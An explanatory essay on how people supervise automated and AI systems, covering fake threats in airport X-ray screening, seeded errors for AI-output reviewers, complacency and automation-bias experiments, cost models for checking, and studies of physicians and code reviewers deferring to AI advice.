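Weapons are rare in passengers' bags, so airports add fake ones to the X-ray images. In threat image projection, a computer merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the system shows that the threat was fake and records whether the screener found it. The US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce the technique at checkpoints in June 2000, hoping to make screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Many countries now require it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of the fakes must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

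The EU also limits each session at the X-ray screen to 20 minutes, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Unlike the fakes, which address rarity, this limit addresses the decline over time.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the fakes work because the performance data are classified. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the job more engaging. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the fakes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, however, cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners.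 The 95% figure comes from different tests, but the gap is a reason not to assume that screeners catch real threats as often as fakes.

One reason they may differ is that some of the fake images look fake. At the European airport, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images for realism. They found visible flaws in 24%, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and an unlikely scene in 26%, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images, including 65% of those projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those projected into bags. The screeners had just spent an hour learning what flaws to look for, so they may notice fewer at work, and they rated only 14% of the images as artificial overall. Still, a screener who learns to recognise bad image editing could score very well on the fakes without getting better at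 finding real threats.

### Planting errors for AI reviewers

Seeded errors serve the same purpose in AI output. Leigh Coney, the consultant who recommended rotating reviewers, also suggests in American Banker that companies periodically insert errors into AI outputs, record whether reviewers catch them and share the results anonymously with the team. The article doesn't describe a trial of this. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people looked for letters or simulated tumours.

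When Becker and colleagues scattered 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which had a target, people found more of the ordinary targets. In one version, their hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. False alarms stayed rare, and eye tracking showed that people looked earlier at shapes resembling the planted target. Becker and colleagues therefore think that planting improves the search itself and doesn't merely loosen people's criterion for reporting a target, though there were too few false alarms to calculate either change properly.

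Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they tested planted targets as a replacement for the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram. Volunteers looked for letters or fuzzy discs, and planted cases raised the share of displays with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling displays with a target from those without. In the letter search, they took 22.8 seconds to declare a display empty, up from 13.5. Chen and Howe had hoped to go on to a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one. The volunteers changed their behaviour even though they knew about the planted targets, so an employer need not keep the practice secret.

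In an office, raising the apparent error rate from 1% to 10% would take 100 seeded drafts for every 1,000 real ones. If an ideal reviewer with d′ = 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally adjusts to the new rate, they would catch between four and five of the ten real errors instead of one, but wrongly flag about 18 real drafts instead of fewer than one. They would also read 10% more drafts. Seeding is worthwhile only where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

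The most serious limitation of planting errors is that reviewers may get better at finding only the kind that is planted. Becker and colleagues had people search for both a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. Chen and Howe describe earlier work in which showing a water bottle on 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared on 1%. Training has a similar weakness. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which practice at spotting knives did not carry over to knives of other sizes. Letters and knives are visual shapes, and a reader looking for "a claim the source doesn't support" might generalise better, but that would need to be tested on error types left out of the planted set.

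Planted errors are also hard to make realistic. A colleague who changes a date by hand creates a typist's error, which may look nothing like the model's own. Real mistakes from past output are better material, but a collection of them includes only mistakes that somebody caught. It would lack the kinds that reviewers always overlook, which are the ones they most need to practice finding. The collection also goes out of date when the company changes models.

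Feedback should be immediate and concentrate on the seeded errors. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, planting targets without feedback improved detection only of the target planted often. Adding feedback also somewhat improved detection of the target planted less often, perhaps because without it people missed about 30% of the planted targets and learned nothing from them. Caruso and colleagues' findings about feedback on every item suggest that confirming every correctly approved draft could do harm. Coney's anonymous team results come too late to show reviewers the error they have just missed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that misleading people about their performance also helps, but planted errors can raise expectations without lying to staff.

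Seeded errors can also produce a misleading score. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has a catch rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling enough results for statistical analysis and drawing on a large, representative library of threats. The employer should also count false alarms on real drafts.

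An error planted in a contract, unlike a gun projected on a screen, changes the real document, so a reviewer who misses it approves a contract with a known fault. Evans and colleagues faced the same danger with their mammograms. They gave the planted cases fictitious names and identity numbers and blocked them from any official interpretation. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report was then told that the case was a plant. The safest equivalent is a complete dummy draft that the software cannot send to anyone. If the error has to go into a live document, the system should keep the original, hold the document until the review is over and then restore the correct text, even if the reviewer has rewritten the sentences around it. With an AI agent, the dummy action should run in a sealed copy of the system, since approving a command may carry it out before anyone can explain that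 it was a test.

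## Complacency toward reliable automation

The radiologists and baggage screeners who missed rare targets were looking at the images, but a supervisor can also miss a fault by not looking. Complacency means checking less than is justified, so to show it, a researcher has to know both how often the person checked and how often they should have. In most early studies, researchers had neither figure and counted missed failures instead.

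Researchers took the term "complacency" from aviation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the coding manual for NASA's database of aviation incidents, which defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". It reports an experiment with 24 people that tested whether automation could produce this state in the laboratory. The full study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reports two experiments with 40 people.

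### The flight simulation experiments

In the 1992 report, participants handled three tasks at once in separate computer windows. They did two by hand, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred and switching pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third, monitoring four temperature and pressure gauges, was mostly automated. A gauge's pointer drifted from the middle sixteen times every ten minutes. Usually the automation detected this fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

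For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, with some having automation that caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block and others having automation that caught 9. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

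Detection did not differ significantly between the two conditions in the first ten minutes, but people with variable automation caught more of its failures in every later block. According to the 1993 paper, the conditions diverged at about 20 minutes. After the fourth block, people with variable automation were catching more than 80% of the failures, while detection in the constant condition stayed low. The automation stopped working for the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment. People in the constant condition then improved, but they still detected less than the others.

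The researchers could rule out several other explanations for the difference. The two groups had been equally good at the gauge task when they did it by hand, they responded equally fast, and they did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks. The average number of failures was also the same in both conditions. Within the constant condition, people whose automation failed seven times per block did no better than those whose automation failed twice. This is surprising given the prevalence effect, but with only 24 people divided among four versions of the automation, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

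The results only partly support the claim, for which this experiment is often cited as proof, that users gradually stop checking a system that works. Detection in the constant condition was poor early on, and the gap widened largely because the other group improved. Automation that misses 7 faults in 16 is also hardly reliable. The researchers attributed the difference to how consistently the automation behaved. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. By this account, variable automation would keep users from settling on one view.

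The 1993 paper also found that when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This second result gets less attention than the first but matters more for designing a job.

### Attention shared among tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, centred their account on this second result. From their review of the experiments, they concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Someone with too much to do attends to the tasks that will go wrong without them, and a task that a machine is already doing seems to need them least. Both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice does not eliminate the problem. They also saw an overlap between complacency and automation bias.

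On this account, complacency and the vigilance decrement have different remedies. A break helps someone who has watched one dull display for too long. Complacency appeared in these experiments only when people were busy with other tasks, so the remedy is to reduce that other work. The same remedy would also apply to Casner and Schooler's airline pilots, who missed more callouts when they were busy with something else.

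A lawyer who sets aside an hour to read one AI draft is close to the condition in which people watched only the gauges, while a programmer who answers messages as three agents edit code is closer to the condition with three tasks. Time set aside for review should therefore help the programmer more than another warning that AI makes mistakes, since participants in the experiment were warned about errors from the start. How much it would help is uncertain, because a glance is enough to see that a pointer has moved, but a person can read a page of text with full attention and still miss an error.

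Handing the task back to the person now and then is a more practical way to keep users alert than making an AI system less consistent. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* gives this as an example of how complacency can be prevented. The other experiment in the 1992 report suggests that handing tasks back does little harm, at least over short periods. Participants alternated four times between ten minutes of automation and ten minutes or more of manual work, and did not perform significantly worse when they took a task back. An office could similarly have staff write, say, every tenth summary themselves.

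### Comparing people with an optimal monitor

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that none of this proves anyone was complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as saying that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals, when the fault may lie in poor system design. Nobody can watch every display all the time, so even an optimal operator checks each one at intervals and will miss some faults that come and go between checks. They therefore argued that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the operator checked less often than an optimal one would have.

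Each gauge fault that the automation missed lasted ten seconds. If the best way to divide attention among the three tasks was to glance at the gauges every 20 seconds, a perfect monitor would miss half of these faults, and a 50% detection rate would not indicate complacency. To identify complacency, an experimenter needs to record where people looked and calculate where they should have looked. These participants were also following an instruction to concentrate on the other two tasks.

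*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to calculate the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation of this kind. In the model, that pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others did. However, they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. This is only partial evidence against complacency, because their monitoring was still less efficient than that of the others. The conclusion also depends on the penalties set in the model for looking and for missing a fault.

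How often a person should check an AI agent's work depends on how much of it an early mistake would spoil. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found that they typically checked a result, searched the agent's steps for the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Checking only at the end means more steps to search and redo, while checking every step takes so much time that one participant would rather have done the task alone. Zhou and colleagues calculated intermediate checkpoints that would minimise total time and tested them with 48 people. Tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the checkpoints. So a person who skips most steps may be monitoring sensibly.

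### When a check is worth its cost

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who must decide whether to check a draft at all. As before, p is the AI's error rate and h the reviewer's catch rate. Let L now be the loss that an escaped error causes and c the cost of a check. A check finds and prevents an error with probability p × h, so on average it saves p × h × L. It pays when

p × h × L > c

Suppose an escaped error costs $500, a check takes $4 of someone's time and the reviewer catches 60% of errors.

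| Error rate | Catch rate | Average loss avoided | Result of a $4 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | $6.00 | Gains $2.00 |
| 1.33% | 60% | $4.00 | Breaks even |
| 0.5% | 60% | $1.50 | Loses $2.50 |
| 2% | 40% | $4.00 | Breaks even |

Passing drafts unread is reasonable at an error rate of 0.5%, even though some errors will escape, but complacent at 2%. If an escaped error costs $5,000, checking is worthwhile at both rates. The last row uses a lower catch rate, as the prevalence effect predicts when errors become rare. Checking then stops being worthwhile sooner than it would if the catch rate stayed constant. The formula slightly overstates the value of checking because it leaves out the cost of repairing errors and investigating false alarms.

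Reviewers can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which an error, if there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average. After V minutes the chance of having found it is 1 − e^(−V/κ). If an error costs R minutes to repair and C minutes when it escapes, the reviewer should continue until another minute of searching saves less than a minute of expected trouble. For an AI with error rate q, this gives

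V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(C − R)

If the AI's error rate is below q†, the reviewer should not check at all. In Lijo's example κ is 5, R is 10 and C is 600, so q† is 0.85%. If the AI errs 10% of the time, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft, and 0.85% of drafts will still go out with an error. In the model, as the AI improves, the reviewer spends less time checking, and the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85% until the AI's own error rate falls below q†.

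In the model, a reviewer who believes that the AI errs 1% of the time when the true rate is 10% checks for less than a minute, and 8.5% of drafts go out wrong. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes of checking but loses 33.5 minutes per draft once somebody has dealt with the consequences. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

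All this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, and a run of good drafts is weaker evidence of that rate than it seems. An AI that errs 2% of the time has a 36% chance of producing 50 correct drafts in a row. A reviewer who catches only 60% of its errors has a 55% chance of finding none in 50 drafts, because drafts with missed errors look correct. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Few people keep such a count before they relax, and once they stop checking, they stop collecting evidence that could change their mind.

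### When someone else bears the loss

The reviewer is often not the one who suffers when an error gets through. In the example with a 2% error rate, a check costs $4 of effort and saves the organisation $6 on average. But if the reviewer's own share of the loss is $50, perhaps in the form of an unpleasant meeting, a check saves the reviewer only 60 cents on average. Checking is then worth the reviewer's effort only if the AI errs more than 13% of the time, and it is never worth the effort if they bear none of the loss.

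An outside observer would call this reviewer complacent, but the reviewer may have judged the AI's reliability correctly. More training about AI errors would not change the reviewer's calculation. A manager who worries about losses but does none of the reading can make the opposite mistake. At an error rate of 0.5%, the manager may order a check of every draft, spending $4 of other people's time to save $1.50.

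The employer could instead pay for each error that the reviewer catches. To cover $4 of effort, the payment would have to be $333 per error at a 2% error rate and $1,333 at 0.5%. The average payment per draft stays the same in this simple case, but the reviewer rarely receives one. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Bastani and Cachon reached a stronger conclusion in a formal analysis, finding that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even motivated supervisors have a limited capacity for review. Paying per catch also encourages reviewers to flag anything doubtful, so the employer would have to count false alarms too.

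### Complacency as a folk label

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) doubted that complacency explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, they used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers treat as scientific. They argued that such an idea replaces one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into measurable parts, that it cannot be falsified, and that people easily extend it to situations it was never meant for. An investigator can infer complacency when an operator misses a failure, and then give complacency as the reason for the miss. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus more on what people do and less on unobservable states of mind.

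Aerossurance describes an analysis by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005. The most common classification was "complacency and over familiarity", which applied to 75% of cases. A category that broad does little to distinguish one case from another. In a 2015 near miss close to Doncaster, the whole team agreed that complacency had played a part. They had walked back along a line open to trains before lunch without trouble, and assumed they could do so again afterwards. Unlike the label, these details suggest specific remedies, such as a rule about when to stop the trains.

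Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this critique and an earlier one in 2008. They argued that many experiments support the field's main concepts and that researchers can define and measure them. However, they defended only mental workload, trust in automation and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), so their reply does not settle whether complacency deserves the same standing.

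The critics are right about many uses of the word "complacency", including its use in accident reports. Their objection is much weaker when a study measures checking directly and compares it with a standard set in advance, because a person can then miss a failure without being counted as complacent. The 1993 study does not meet this test, because it measured missed failures. It does show that the pattern of an automated system's reliability can change how well people supervise it, whether or not the result is called complacency. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, extend their criticism to the field's habit of treating people as components of a work system. That criticism would also apply to the formulas above, which describe a reviewer almost entirely by a catch rate.

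### Training that includes failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) came closer to the measurement that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. In the study, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could call up readings to verify each diagnosis. The researchers compared the readings each participant looked at with those needed for a full check, so they could identify insufficient checking even when the aid was right.

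During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen it fail later checked significantly more of the necessary readings. They still did not check them all, and some participants acted on a wrong diagnosis despite the training, generally after checking little. Checking every necessary reading is a demanding standard, however, because the last few may not have been worth the time.

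The result suggests that new users of an AI system should work through real examples of its mistakes, including some that look convincing, before relying on it for real work. A general warning is a poor substitute. The experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts through months of correct output. Seeded errors have an advantage here because they continue throughout that period. The examples should also match the system's actual error rate and typical faults. Training that makes failures seem ten times as common as they are would lead people to check too much, although by Lijo's reckoning that is the less harmful mistake.

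### Reviewers of AI output after a run of successes

The most direct evidence on how people review AI output comes from software development. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

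| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The comment figures compare each reviewer's first tenth of reviews with their last tenth, and the other rows compare the first half with the second. About half the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' code rose. The longer delay probably reflects a growing queue, because it includes the time a request spends waiting.

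Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. They argue that people who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But checking takes effort, and when errors become rarer each check is less likely to find one, so a well-informed reviewer would also inspect less. The drop in comments is ambiguous too, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The agents' developers updated them during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so the approvals may have been justified.

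Several of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described checking less after the system succeeded, and one had decided to hand over the work after seeing it do a good job. In that study's coding experiment, a visible failure seemed to renew people's scrutiny only until the next correct task. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests instead that checking a chatbot may be a routine that people keep up however much they trust it. A chatbot user can look up a fact or ask again within seconds, whereas operators in the older studies often had no way to verify a recommendation before acting on it. Such a routine is plausible for quick facts, but it does not explain why experienced code reviewers changed their behaviour.

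Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, having a second person look at long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside defects found later. The last is the most promising because reviewers would learn how often the AI has been wrong. Defects found later could also show whether scrutiny fell because the code improved. An independent team would audit a random sample of submissions from the beginning and end of the period, including approved ones, and count how many of the faulty submissions reviewers had approved. If that share grew while the agents' error rate stayed the same, better code could not explain the decline in scrutiny.

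## Automation bias in judgement

Unlike complacency, which concerns how much people check, automation bias concerns what they conclude. A reviewer who reads every pull request closely can still approve a bad one. Similarly, a radiologist might study a scan for two minutes and then report a tumour only because the software marked one.

Failing to check the machine's answer and deferring to it often occur together, since someone who has accepted the answer has little reason to check it. More time for review helps a person who hasn't checked, but it may not help someone who has checked and then deferred to the machine anyway.

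### Omission and commission errors

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automation bias in the 1990s, in work connected with NASA, and distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a doctor overlooks a fracture that the software left unmarked. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's instruction without verifying it, or despite evidence against it, as when a doctor puts a healthy arm in plaster because the software marked a fracture.

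*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The other half worked without the aid as a comparison, because people also miss events when they work without a machine. The experimenters warned the group with the aid that it could fail, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six more.

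| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall than students without it, because they got about 11 more ordinary events right and about six more wrong among the 12 events that were unannounced or had wrong instructions. If a mistake on one of those 12 had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aid would have done more harm than good.

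The aid announced 94% of events, but on average the students thought it announced only 81%, so exaggerated trust does not explain these errors. Students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The omission errors may be partly due to complacency, since the students had several tasks to do at once and nobody recorded where they looked.

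### Overlooking evidence or discounting it

A person can make a commission error by never looking at the gauge, or by looking at it and believing the machine anyway. To separate these causes, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine hearing a loud bang while flying an aircraft. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing, and the pilot has to shut one down. The students made this choice 18 times, with different figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges and for the distance to an airport.

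Participants generally chose whichever source was more reliable, and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to seek out other evidence. In similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant, participants again showed no preference for the computer, but they did prefer doing something to doing nothing, for example when inaction might release radiation. Automated aids usually recommend an action, so a preference for acting may account for some commission errors.

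These scenarios made the judgement unusually easy because they stated how reliable each source was. A doctor who disagrees with an AI system doesn't have those percentages to compare. In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick themselves attributed commission errors partly to ignoring other information and partly to believing the aid had better judgement.

### Second crew members, training and accountability

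Airliners have two pilots, so Skitka also tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. Of 144 students, 48 flew the simulation alone and 96 flew in pairs, with the co-pilot helping to monitor while doing multiplication problems. Pairs and people working alone did not differ significantly in how many errors of either kind they made. Adding "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no significant effect either.

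Training had a partial effect. Students who learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Students who also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59, or 43%. None of the training reduced omission errors. This makes sense because trained people can doubt an instruction they see, but an omission error begins when no instruction appears. A notice under every chatbot answer that AI can make mistakes is more like the "Verify" label than the training.

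The researchers also studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's performance to someone else. In the experiment published in 2000, students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Employers have no reason to expect the same benefit from holding reviewers accountable for speed.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots responded differently. The pilots, who worked on computerised airliners, flew simulated scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Holding them accountable made no significant difference, perhaps because airline pilots already answer for every flight. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this link only afterwards,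 and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

More recent experiments suggest that accountability also matters with generative AI. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 people, including 160 service employees. People with little accountability for monitoring the AI's output were more likely to confirm false information, especially when tasks were complex or numerous. Le and Kunz call this "AI complacency" and treat it as an intentional failure to validate, so the term covers both failures that the older research separates. Two of their main outcomes, a tendency to make commission errors and a willingness to oversee the AI, are weaker evidence than mistakes in real work.

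### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers have tested automation bias in experts most directly in medicine. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts that accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong, even among very experienced readers. Inexperienced readers then got about 20% of the cases right and very experienced ones about 45%, compared with around 80% for both when the suggestion was right.

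In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues describe a similar test with a language model, which they ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

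| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did not lower scores in those cases, the loss in the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The course evidently did not fully protect participants from the errors. Because all of them had taken it, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

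The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because nobody worked without advice. The 14 points combine the help that correct advice would have given with whatever harm the wrong advice did. If physicians working alone would have scored 73%, the partly flawed set of recommendations did no net harm. If they would have scored 80%, it lowered their score by about seven points.

Physicians do not always defer to a language model. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians' diagnostic scores were 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model scored 92% on its own, so the physicians would have scored far higher if they had simply adopted its answers. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm from reliance on AI only suggestive, because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

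### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter may also be slow to abandon it. On this view, the trial shows that bad advice leads to bad diagnoses, but not that the effect is specific to automation. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, gives the aim as measuring "the extent and patterns of automation bias", but comparing the trial's two groups cannot separate that bias from the general effect of wrong information.

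Research on diagnostic suggestions in general gives the objection some support. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggestions than to reject incorrect ones. One would expect this if people tend to accept any plausible diagnosis they are given. The study does not show that they accept a colleague's suggestions as readily as a computer's, which is the point in dispute.

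The missing control group would be physicians who receive the same wrong diagnoses, in the same words, but believe a human colleague wrote them. If their accuracy falls as much as it does with advice labelled as AI, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that the effect is ordinary anchoring, in which people's answers shift toward one they saw early. A larger fall under the AI label would suggest an effect specific to machine advice.

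Even that would not quite prove a bias, because physicians who give more weight to an AI system in general would lose more from its wrong advice but also gain more from its correct advice. The experiment would therefore need correct and incorrect advice from each source, and a group with no advice to show which way each kind shifts physicians' judgements. It would also have to be much larger. With 22 physicians in each group, the original estimate had a margin of error of almost six points either way. Reducing that to three points would take about 80 physicians per group, and the difference in effect between an AI label and a human one might well be smaller than three points.

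Excessive deference to AI output is a patient-safety problem for a hospital whatever the cause, but the cause affects what the hospital should do. If people defer because the output is labelled as AI, training about AI's weaknesses could reduce the deference. If they anchor on any answer they see, changing when they see it would make more sense.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing procedures make people think for themselves, usually by requiring them to answer before they see the AI's answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) summarises an influential experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which tested three such procedures. One required people to answer first, one delayed the AI's recommendation, and one let people choose whether and when to see it. These procedures reduced over-reliance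 more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the procedures that reduced it most.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, published by Orson Xu and colleagues in August 2026, in which laypeople, medical students and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI system. The experienced physicians remained accurate when the AI was wrong, while the students deferred to its errors more often. But both physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion, so the obvious remedy is to have them answer first.

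A stricter test gave a different result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 people classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the recording. The others listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the recommendation and could revise.

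Everyone learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The 40 recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block, less often than the AI, and only 58% of the time by the last block. They rejected many of the AI's wrong answers, but from the second block onward they did worse than the answer-first group did before seeing the recommendations. That group's unassisted accuracy hardly changed across blocks, so its members would have been better off keeping their first answers.

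Answering first did not improve accuracy. In the last block, the group that answered first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it is poor evidence that answering first does harm.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported the AI's decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed it. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, although these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

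### Why a first answer may not be enough

A little arithmetic shows why a person might give way. When two sources answer a yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the person is right with probability a and the AI with probability r, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

This is above one half whenever r is larger than a. The table shows the results for a listener who is right 75% of the time.

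| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten cases | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96%, as advertised | 2.7 | 89% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 25% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 0% |

A listener who believes the 96% figure should defer to the AI almost every time. Deferring that often becomes a serious mistake when the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, but the listener has little warning of the drop. Disagreements rise from three in ten to between four and five in ten, which could easily be chance with so few cases. Answering first reveals a disagreement but not who is right. It should help most when people have good reason to trust their own judgement, which may be why Xu's experienced physicians coped better than the students.

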